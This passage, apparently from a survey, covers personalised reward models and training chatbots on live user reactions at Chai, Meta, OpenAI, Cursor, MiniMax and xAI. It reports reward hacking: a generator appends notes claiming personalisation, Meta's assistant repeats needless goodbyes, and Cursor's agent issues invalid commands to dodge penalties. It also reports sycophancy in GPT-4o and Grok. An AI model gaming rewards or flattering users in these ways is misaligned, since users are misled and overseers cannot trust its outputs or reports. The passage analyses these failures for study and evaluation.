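The researchers also fitted new weights for each user on the pooled model's features. Accuracy was 62.9%, almost the same as without personalisation. A model trained on everyone's choices without knowing who made them probably never learns the features that divide people, and adding personal weights afterwards can't supply those features.

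The large language models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when the prompt included ten of a user's choices. However, the prompt instructed them to judge quality impartially and did not mention that the examples came from one person with particular tastes. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well prompts work when they ask a model to predict what a specific person would choose.

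### Other ways to represent a user

Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning, an influential alternative, in 2024. An encoder network turns a few of a user's comparisons into a latent variable, which serves as the user embedding for the reward model. The method needs no fitting for a new user, and the original tests used only two to eight comparisons. A 2026 successor, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, combines this method with weighted features. It also infers each user's preferences from a separate reference set of comparisons.

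The encoder seems to gain little from extra comparisons. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, tested it against their own weighted-sum method on simulated users. With five comparisons, answers personalised by the encoder beat the original model's answers 78% of the time, and answers personalised by the weighted sum did so 77% of the time. With 20 comparisons, the rates were 80% for the encoder and 85% for the weighted sum.

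Shenfeld and colleagues' software also chooses which questions to ask. After each of the user's choices, it calculates which combination of weights is still most uncertain and generates two answers that differ in that respect. For Cara, the next pair would be a short, warm answer and a long, cool one. If she picks the short one again, brevity is probably what matters to her. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

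They then tested the method on 28 volunteers. Each made 15 comparisons to set their weights and another 15 between GPT-4o's default answer and a personalised version. The volunteers chose the personalised version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The test did not include a comparison with answers personalised for someone else. In the image study by Maerten and colleagues, nearly half of the improvement came from pictures that people liked better whoever they were meant for, and the same could be true here.

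Low-rank reward models use similar mathematics. They treat rewards as a table with a row for every user and a column for every possible answer, and assume that each row is a weighted sum of a few basic rows. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each user's weights to be positive or zero and to add up to 1. The model therefore needs a separate feature that rewards coolness to represent someone who dislikes warmth.

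Bose and colleagues tested their model, LoRe, on PRISM, a dataset of ratings by real people. With about four comparisons from each new user, it predicted 71% of choices, compared with 61% for a pooled model. But Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the released code stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so brackets and quotation marks identified the rejected answers. When they corrected this bug, accuracy in their replication fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model it started from. The bug also affected the published figures, according to private correspondence they cite with the LoRe team, so the 71% is not evidence that four comparisons are enough.

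A developer can also give the user's preferences directly to the generator. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an embedding for each user that acts like ten extra tokens in front of the prompt. They used DPO to train the embeddings and the generator together. Part of the loss used a generic embedding shared by all users, which new users receive until they have their own.

A written profile in the prompt needs no ratings and works from the first message. The user can write it, or a language model can summarise the user's past ratings and conversations. Memory features in chat products build a similar text automatically as people chat. In the five-day test by Akbulut and colleagues, several changes in how people related to the chatbot came mainly from repeated use, not personalisation, but people with personalised chatbots did differ in how they sought advice and shared information.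 Memory may therefore change the behaviour it records.

| Method | What a new user provides | What happens for a new user | Users in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward features (Barreto and colleagues) | 10 to 30 comparisons | Software fits new weights | Simulated |
| Chosen questions (Shenfeld and colleagues) | 10 to 20 comparisons | Software fits weights after each choice | Mostly simulated, plus 28 volunteers |
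| Latent variable (Poddar and colleagues) | 2 to 8 comparisons | An encoder reads them, with no fitting | Simulated |
| Low-rank model (Bose and colleagues) | About 4 to 50 comparisons | Software fits new weights | Simulated and real, with the PRISM figures unreliable |
| Embedding in the generator (Kirk and colleagues) | Ratings, about 45 per person on average | Generic embedding until the next training run | 530 people |
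| Written profile | A description, or past ratings to summarise | Works at once | 530 people in the same study |
| Product memory (Akbulut and colleagues) | Nothing beyond normal use | Starts empty and fills up | 992 people |

### Answers that only look personal

Optimising against a personalised reward model can produce answers that mention the user without suiting them. Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, gave a seven-billion-parameter generator a user profile with each question. They trained it with PPO against a Bradley–Terry reward model that returned a single number. The answers became long, and the generator learned to end them with a note saying they took the user's traits into account. This note raised the reward but did little to improve the answer.

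The researchers give an example of the kind of answer they wanted to prevent. A user asked for hotel restaurants near a robotics exhibition in Shanghai. The answer addressed the user by name, mentioned the user's Tesla and compared a restaurant's atmosphere to the precision of a servo motor. It ended with a list of the parts of the user's profile that were taken into account.

Their alternative, Critique-Post-Edit, uses a reward model that writes a critique before it scores an answer. The model rates helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness from −5 to +5, and the reward is the sum of these scores weighted by 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25 respectively. The generator then rewrites its answer using the critique, and PPO trains the generator on the original answers and a sample of the rewrites. The researchers kept the total number of answers per question the same in all three versions below.

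| Training | Wins against GPT-4o, adjusted for length | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Single-number reward | 51.8% | 995 tokens |
| Reward with written critiques | 59.5% | 409 tokens |
| Critiques and rewrites | 64.1% | 447 tokens |

The critiques cut the length by more than half and still raised the win rate. Yet the two kinds of reward model were almost equally accurate on a fixed test of which answer suited a user better. At 14 billion parameters, the single-number model scored 78.7% and the critiquing model 80.6%. Fixed-test accuracy was an equally poor guide in the image searches with HPSv3.

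Choosing rewrites at random worked better than choosing those with the highest rewards. With half of the rewrites in the training data, the win rate was 64.1% for random selection and 57.0% for selection by reward. The researchers think the generator also needs to be trained on unsuccessful rewrites.

The experiment does not show how much the written critiques contributed by themselves, because the new reward model also scored naturalness separately, with instructions that penalised robotic and verbose writing. A developer could add such a score without any critiques. None of the people described in the profiles judged the answers. GPT-4o labelled the training data, and another language model judged the results. That judge agreed with three human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, but the experts were also guessing what someone else would like.

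### Predicting real people

PRISM is one of the few datasets that link ratings to the people who gave them. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who wrote their own prompts and rated answers from 21 language models on a slider. Two-thirds of the conversations were meant to be about the participants' values or controversial subjects, where people were likely to disagree.

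So far, personal weights have added almost nothing to predictions on these data. Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part, then compared predictions with and without the personal part on PRISM and Community Alignment, a newer dataset from five countries. On Community Alignment, the shared part predicted about 67% of choices, three percentage points more than the original reward model. Adding the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, even though the typical user had supplied 225 comparisons. For new users with five comparisons, it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. On both datasets, a person's own weights predicted their choices no better than those of another user chosen at random.

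The method can detect personal preferences when they are strong. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83% when the researchers planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, with half the users on each side. The method could still have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the underlying network does not represent well.

Kirk and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in PRISM-X, for which they invited 530 of the original participants back after two years. Each person talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which: a generic model, one with a written profile of the participant in its prompt, one trained on everyone's ratings, and one with a personal embedding. People preferred both trained models to the other two, but the personal embedding was only marginally better than training on everyone's ratings. This is the strongest evidence available on the question because the judges were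 the people whose preferences the system had learned.

PRISM may make personalisation look weaker than it is, because tastes can change in two years and the original models were told to keep their answers to 50 words, which left little room for differences in length and layout. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of stated preferences and ratings, notes that some variation in feedback may also come from people changing their minds between one occasion and the next. No reward model can predict that variation from old ratings.

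Differences in style seem larger when answers have no length limit. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) studied 128,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They estimated that, of the properties studied, accuracy mattered most to voters on average, but voters differed in how much they cared about it and in whether they liked tables or long answers.

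The researchers used their estimates to predict how often a user would prefer a selected answer to one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in their sample. The predicted rate was 54% when they selected among ten models' answers by the prompt alone, and 65% when they used both the prompt and the user's tastes. Forty simulated comparisons recovered 58% of the difference in value between these two strategies. Adding a written note about the user's tastes to Gemini's prompt did about as well, at 68% on a smaller set of prompts. Combining notes with selection among several models reached 77%.

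These figures come from a statistical model of voters, and no voter saw the selected answers. The tastes used for the notes and the scores for the results both come from this model, which favours the notes. Some of the variation it attributes to differences between people may reflect one person wanting different things at different times. The results show how much personalisation could help if tastes are as stable as the model assumes. They don't contradict PRISM-X, in which profiles based on demographics and past ratings did worse than training.

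Reward models are more accurate on benchmarks where the answers differ more clearly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) pairs an answer that follows a user's own criteria with one that violates them, and the best reward model chose correctly 75.9% of the time. Ordinary choices are harder because both answers may satisfy a person's criteria.

Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones when testing how well a generator fits one person's preferences. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant and repeat the experiment. It reproduced the overall ranking of the four chatbots, but it predicted individuals' judgements far less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. The simulated users were also much more alike than the real ones. Simulations can therefore help a developer decide which methods are worth testing, but the accuracy figures of Barreto and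 colleagues are weak evidence of how well reward features would fit a real customer.

### What should be allowed to vary

Few people object to personalising tone, length or format. If Ana gets two sentences and Ben gets two paragraphs, neither loses anything. Personalising facts is harder to justify, because the right way to treat a wine stain does not depend on who is asking. Safety rules often protect other people, so a user's preference is not enough reason to relax them.

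The PRISM survey by Kirk and colleagues lends some support to this division. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at 86 to 89 on average, with little disagreement. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their own values at 54 on average, and their scores varied widely.

Agreement in a survey does not guarantee that personal weights will protect accuracy. Suppose answer B told Ben to put the shirt in the dryer before the stain was gone, which can set the stain, and that A scores 1 on accuracy and B scores 0.4. If Ben's choices imply a weight of 1 on accuracy, A's total is 2.5 and B's is 3.1, so Ben gets the bad advice. Fixing the accuracy weight at 3 for every user would reverse the order, with 4.5 for A and 3.9 for B. But if Ben's weight on warmth were 5 instead of 3, B would win again.

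Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-made features for agreed measures such as safety and factuality. As the example shows, developers would also have to stop users' ratings from lowering the weights on those features. If a rule should never be broken, it is safer to discard answers that break it before the personalised reward model ranks the rest.

In *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), Kirk, Vidgen, Röttger and Hale proposed a broader scheme. The law would set limits that nobody could change, developers could add their own restrictions, and users could adjust the model within both sets of limits. The scheme specifies who decides, but developers would still have to work out which adjustments are harmless.

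Personalising only style is difficult when the features are learned, because they come without labels. A feature that looks like warmth may partly measure agreement with the user, which would make sycophancy look like a matter of taste. Eldagla and colleagues tried to interpret their reward model using examples that a language model had written of qualities such as confidence and repetition. When a different language model wrote the examples, the measured direction for repetition was mostly unrelated to the first and slightly opposed to it. A developer who wants to personalise only style would do better to start with properties that software can count, such as length, tables and emoji.

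Defenders of personalisation reply that pooled models impose preferences too. Barreto and colleagues point out that always giving the majority's answer fails everyone who prefers a different one. Kirk and colleagues add that pooling hides the circumstances of particular raters and treats their preferences as universal. A chatbot trained by a few dozen contractors can reflect their manners and politics without anyone deciding that it should.

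This reply is persuasive for questions of taste and many questions of value, but it does not justify giving people different facts. Religion, family and politics are the hardest cases because answers about them often mix facts with values. A developer could keep the factual part the same for everyone and let users choose how much their own outlook shapes the rest. Giving users this choice would also suit the participants in PRISM-X, who favoured systems that ask for their preferences over ones that infer them from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles.

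## Training chatbots on live users' reactions

The people in PRISM-X rated answers because researchers asked them to. A company whose chatbot is in daily use can also learn from what users do unprompted, such as which replies they mark, when they stop typing and whether they come back the next day. It can then check the retrained model with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of the product and compares how the groups behave. Often the company trains the model on the same reactions it uses to measure success, so a good test result may show only that training changed those reactions as intended, not that the answers are better.

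### Longer chats and returning users

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used its chat logs to make these characters more engaging. The company used best-of-N without retraining the chatbot, a six-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels. The chatbot generated four candidates for each reply, and a small reward model chose among them.

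The researchers trained one reward model to predict whether the user would continue the conversation. A second predicted whether the user would accept the reply without regenerating it, and a third predicted whether both would happen. The researchers assigned a separate group of new users to each reward model, followed the groups for 30 days, and compared them with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

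| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. This may be because a reply can keep someone typing just by ending with a question, whereas a user who regenerates a reply has usually found something wrong with it. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows is probably real, but the gap between the last two may not be.

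Star ratings were less useful. The app asked for a rating on 5% of replies, and 84% of the answers were the maximum of four stars, so most of the information was in the few low ratings. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. One trained to predict three stars or more lengthened them by 9.8%.

Conversation length also depends on how quickly the chatbot replies. When the researchers added one second of delay to each reply, conversations became 3% shorter. A developer who compares engagement between a slow model and a fast one is therefore partly measuring speed.

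### Hearts on Meta's assistant

Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose assistant, lets users press and hold on a reply to add a heart. About one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how Meta trained the assistant to earn more hearts and tested three versions on live users.

The team wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, easy to read as approval, and connected with long-term use. They measured long-term use by retention, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the assistant. Even after adjusting for how much people used the assistant on their first day, the team found that hearts correlated more strongly with retention than thumbs up did, and that thumbs down correlated negatively with it. But people who put hearts on a chatbot's messages might have come back anyway. The team reported how the retrained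 versions changed the number of hearts, but not whether they changed retention.

The training data consisted of one million replies, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. The team selected the data so that a tenth of the replies had hearts. The trained reward model scored a reply with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy probably comes from recognising the type of conversation, because hearts are concentrated in conversations involving companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often mark a friendly goodbye.

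A side experiment suggests that such single reactions can still teach a model to rank replies. The team trained one reward model on a public set of comparisons and another on the same set with one reply removed from each pair. The second was only 3% less accurate at choosing between two replies, and the gap shrank with more data.

The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter chatbot using three reward models, weighted 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts. For each prompt, the chatbot generated four replies and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty. Each version answered at least a million prompts in the A/B test.

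| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% in one version and by 28% in the strongest, which received 280 more hearts per million prompts. More than 998,000 of every million replies still received none. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

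The 9.7% increase is also less certain than it looks. The team's significance test treated every prompt as independent, but the experiment assigned users to versions, and one user may send many prompts and put hearts on several replies. If each user sends ten prompts and the correlation between any two of that user's reactions is 0.05, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times what the team assumed. The 9.7% increase had a p-value of 0.034, which would rise above the usual 0.05 threshold if the variance were only 17% higher. The 28% increase would stay significant until the variance was about nine times as high.

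The helpfulness score fell by 0.07 and 0.25, or about 4% and 16%. The percentages mean little because the helpfulness model learned from comparisons and its scale has no natural zero. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the drops mean that the baseline's answer would win about 52% and 56% of comparisons, respectively. That is a modest loss, though large enough for a company to notice. Violations on prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies rose by about an eighth in both retrained versions, although the team describes helpfulness and safety as maintained.

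### What the hearts taught the chatbot

The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but its replies stayed about the same length. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye more often. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, the version with the highest weight on hearts replied "Bye!" each time and wished the user a fantastic day. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward through features that do not improve its output. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the reward model had learned to score endings highly.

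The team reported visible reward hacking only at the highest weight, because only that version repeated its goodbyes. But the share of replies containing "bye" had already nearly tripled at a weight of 0.1, so developers who count phrases will notice the problem earlier than those who wait for absurd transcripts.

However, goodbyes probably explain little of the increase in hearts. The strongest version produced about 21,000 more goodbyes per million prompts than the baseline. In the training data, a reply with "bye" was twice as likely as an average reply to get a heart. If adding a goodbye raises the chance from 0.1% to 0.2%, those 21,000 goodbyes would account for only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. The warmer tone is a more likely source of the rest.

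The reward model had two weaknesses more serious than the goodbyes. It sometimes gave valid refusals low scores, since users seldom put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the relevant examples out of the training data helped only slightly, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. The model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

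Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, the heart model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts. The team therefore recommends this score as one of several checks before a release. For the two versions that were trained directly on hearts, the average predicted probability of a heart rose by 18% and 33%, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The predictions had the right direction and order but were too high, as expected once training begins to exploit the model's errors.

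The team suggests, but did not test, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, instead of adding the two rewards together. A goodbye would then still be rewarded at the end of a conversation, but not in reply to a greeting.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

Meta designed its other published system for engagement from the start. Nie and colleagues built 15 versions of the model behind the characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight by April 2025. In each cycle, they collected new conversations, had annotators choose the more engaging replies, updated the reward models, retrained the chatbot and ran a seven-day A/B test.

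The team measured engagement by breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of periods, such as days, in which a user is active, averaged over all users in the group. Depth is the total amount of use, such as messages sent, divided by the number of users who were active at least once.

| User | Days active | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 140 |
| Ben | 3 | 30 |
| Cara | 1 | 4 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 |

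Breadth is 11 active days out of a possible 28, or 39%. Depth is 174 messages divided by three active users, or 58 messages per user. If Cara dislikes the new version so much that she never sends a message, breadth falls to 36%, but depth rises to 85. A product can increase its depth by driving away light users, so a developer should never report depth without breadth.

The next table gives the results for the eight public versions. The win rates show how often a reward model rated the new version's replies above the previous version's, first on conversations with users and then on internal test conversations. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

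| Version | Win rate, users | Win rate, internal | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7%* | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1%* | +3.8%* |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5%* | +18.2%* |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9%* |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1%* | +19.4%* |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8%* | +11.2%* |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0%* |

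Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements on both measures, but by their figures only six were, because breadth fell slightly for version 8. Four versions improved both measures significantly, which is still a strong record for live experiments. The team calculated its confidence intervals from each user's total activity, which avoids the independence problem in the heart study. A week is too short to show whether people tire of a new style or come to regret the time they spent.

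Some of the gain came from adding pictures. Version 9 introduced them on request, and the team credits them with a 1.7% increase in breadth over a text-only version, which matches the whole gain for that release. In version 10, the chatbot also began to generate pictures without being asked when it predicted that they would enliven the conversation, by writing a prompt for a separate image generator. To train this behaviour, the team kept only examples on which several annotators agreed that a picture suited the moment and that the prompt captured the conversation. Nie and colleagues call these unrequested pictures the main driver of version 10's 2.1% gain, although the release included other changes.

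### Version 12 and the 65% ceiling

After version 12 failed from over-optimisation (see the section on training objectives), the team set a 65% ceiling on the reward-model win rate, with 60% as the ideal. They attribute the failure to the model moving outside the range where the reward model's scores were reliable.

The evidence for that particular ceiling is thin. Nie and colleagues write that the later versions kept to it, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% and the largest increase in breadth of any version. Version 11, at 66.5%, was also among the most successful. Applying the rule strictly would have blocked both releases.

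The gap between the two win rates distinguishes the failed version more clearly. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 points for version 14 and less than 6 points for every other version. One failure isn't enough to establish a threshold, but a model that improves sharply on one set of conversations and gets worse on another deserves a closer look, whatever its average.

### The cost to other abilities

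Nie and colleagues also compared the chatbot with its starting model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, on standard benchmarks. Version 7 was the last before the public launch, and version 14 is the last with published scores.

| Benchmark | Base model | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6% | 79.5% | 84.5% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.5% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
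| School maths (GSM8K) | 95.1% | 92.3% | 93.6% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 68.0% | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 80.5% | 77.4% | 76.2% |
| Basic programming (MBPP) | 86.0% | 66.6% | 55.8% |
| School science (ARC Challenge) | 94.8% | 93.1% | 95.4% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 46.7% | 39.3% | 44.2% |

Version 7 scored lower than the base model on all eight tests, with the largest losses in competition maths and basic programming. A likely cause is that the team replaced much of the base model's own fine-tuning with training for social chat. Reactions from the general public can't have caused the losses, because the public launch came later. Several scores recovered in later versions while engagement continued to grow, so engagement can increase without reducing general knowledge. The programming results are less encouraging, but they matter less here because few people ask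 a fictional character to write code.

The characters became better at staying in character. When testers mildly provoked them, the share of replies that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Over the first eight versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from 47% to 63%. The benchmarks do not measure whether a character contradicts a user who is wrong, and a more positive tone could make such disagreement easier or harder.

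### Why the team did not train directly on thumbs

Nie and colleagues had data on thumbs, hearts and continued chats from millions of conversations. In a small study, the models that predicted continued chats and thumbs up agreed well with the main reward model, and their scores rose from version 7 to version 12. The team still decided against using them as rewards in reinforcement learning because it found four biases.

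Users seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even a good one, and save it for the final answer. A model trained on these ratings therefore learns to give a long answer instead of asking a short question that might have led to a better answer.

Thumbs ratings also cluster at the end of a conversation, when people thank each other and say good night. As a result, the model scores flattery and farewells highly, as the heart model did.

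The third bias is that a model can predict reactions fairly well just by recognising the type of conversation, a shortcut described in the section on training objectives.

The last bias comes from earlier turns. If the user was already delighted two messages ago, a thumbs-up is likely whatever the chatbot writes next, so the model learns to predict ratings from the user's earlier mood and gives too little weight to the reply. During reinforcement learning, all the candidate replies follow the same conversation, so that mood can't help choose between them.

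Meta's two teams drew different conclusions from similar data. The heart team trained directly on the signal, but gave it a small weight and relied on the other rewards to limit its effect. The character team used its signal models only to help rank finished replies for fine-tuning, which limits how much training can exploit those models' errors. The second approach is safer, but its advantage is hard to measure because Meta has not published an A/B test of the two methods on the same product.

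### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several rewards at once, including rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory.

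The evidence before launch was mostly favourable. The update did well on OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said that test users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day.

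The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone disagreed. One member told the reporters that HH "felt off" because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Employees opened a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy, or tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear rather than what was accurate or warranted. OpenAI launched HH despite the objection. Its release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so the objection rested on testers' impressions, while the case for launching had quantitative support.

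The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about the flattery. One jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, by the company's count.

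The restored version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an older version would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding.

### What OpenAI measured and what it believes

In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. It adds that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave the simpler explanation that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

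The mechanism is plausible, since changes that are harmless on their own can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has 20% of the total weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.72 to 0.58. Two engineers then each propose a change that would raise approval's share by ten percentage points. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.62. With both, approval has 40% of the weight and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.64, which testing each change separately would not have revealed.

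OpenAI's posts do not establish that this is what happened, because they include no figures from the A/B test, no weights, and no comparison with the same update without the thumbs reward. Reporters gave a more definite account, in which teams that examined HH found that its training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Those teams had access to the details, but they made their diagnosis under pressure after the event.

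GG complicates this explanation because, if the March version was already too flattering, the thumbs reward added in April cannot be the only cause. OpenAI said in its first statement that it already used thumbs ratings to shape its models, so an earlier use of the same signal may have contributed. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI has seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases, though the company has no evidence of a broad effect.

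OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn thumbs up should do well on the first two whether its answers are better or merely more pleasing. This helps explain why the A/B test didn't reveal the problem. It measured the same kind of approval the model was trained to earn, in a new group of users. The testers' unease was the only independent warning.

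Some users preferred the flattering model and kept using it. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used GPT-4o every day when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026. Some of them protested that the newer model was cold.

### Newer accounts from other companies

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent called Composer, has shortened the training loop to about five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company collects users' responses to the current model, turns them into rewards, updates the weights and runs a set of tests before release. In an A/B test, the agent's edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may account for some of the drop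 in complaints.

The agent found two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid tool command, such as a malformed request to read a file. The agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures were not penalized. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as bad outcomes. Later, the agent began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Its editing rate fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward.

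Thumbs feedback at Meta had the opposite effect and discouraged clarifying questions. Both effects came from a rule about which turns receive feedback. When questions earn nothing, the model will ask too few if answers earn praise, and too many if edits risk blame. A developer can check for either problem before training by calculating the average reward for each type of turn.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make reward hacking easier to catch, because people with work to do will complain about it. This is reasonable for code, which either runs or doesn't, but less convincing for flattery, because the users who receive it are the least likely to object.

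MiniMax, the company behind the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, has moved in the opposite direction. MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* explains that until mid-2024 the company judged new models by how long users kept using the app, how much time they spent on it and how many turns they took. Results often took a week or more. Long-term users also resisted any change to a familiar character, even when the company considered the new model better, and some switched back to the old one. A poor result could therefore mean that the model was worse or merely unfamiliar.

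MiniMax now relies more on simulated 100-turn conversations, in which another model looks for definite errors, such as a character who forgets a relationship or speaks on the user's behalf. The company reports that the results track live performance closely but gives no figure. It also found that users often press "regenerate" at emotional high points, such as a confession of love, to get the scene just right. This casts some doubt on Chai's assumption that a regenerated reply is a bad one.

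A chatbot can also win live comparisons while becoming more sycophantic even when users' reactions are not the main reward. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that users preferred the new chatbot to its predecessor in 64.8% of blind comparisons on live traffic. The company had used AI models as judges to improve the chatbot's style and personality. In a test where a user suggests a wrong answer, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives sycophancy rates of 19% and 23% for the two versions of Grok 4.1, compared with 7% for Grok 4, despite training meant to reduce sycophancy. These figures do not show that whatever users preferred also caused the increase.

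### A click, a continued chat or a return visit

| System | Training signal | Live measure | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai characters | Continued chats and accepted replies | Conversation length and return on day 30 | Longer chats did not bring a matching rise in returns |
| Meta AI | Hearts | Hearts | Needless goodbyes and lower helpfulness |
| Meta's characters | Annotators' choice of the more engaging reply | Regularity and amount of use over a week | Version 12 satisfied the reward model but not users |
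| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Thumbs, among other rewards | Thumbs, preferences and usage | Flattery |
| Composer | Users' responses to the agent's work | Edits kept, complaints and speed | Broken commands and avoided edits |

A click is the easiest of these signals to train on because it applies to one reply and arrives within seconds, but only a small share of users click, and they choose when. Whether the user continues the chat provides a label for every reply, but it counts a satisfied user who leaves as a failure. Neither signal shows whether the conversation should end, and the two can push the same behaviour in opposite directions. Training on hearts halved the number of follow-up questions and taught the chatbot to end conversations, whereas a reward for continued chats would favour follow-up questions and penalise goodbyes.

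Return visits are closer to what a company wants, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that they had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. The company's spokesperson defended the measure by saying that people return to a useful product. That is often true, but people also return to things that flatter them or keep them company. Return visits are also hard to use for training, because if someone receives 40 replies in a week and comes back the next, the data don't show which replies brought them back. The heart team also warns that retention is much harder to predict from a reply than hearts are.

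Companies therefore tend to train on a faster signal and use return visits to choose between finished models. This is still optimisation, similar to best-of-N but with whole models as the candidates. OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the April update and tested a handful on users, and HH stood out. If one candidate is unusually flattering, and flattery brings people back, this procedure will tend to select it even if no training reward is based on return visits. Each extra candidate increases the chance of selecting a flattering model.

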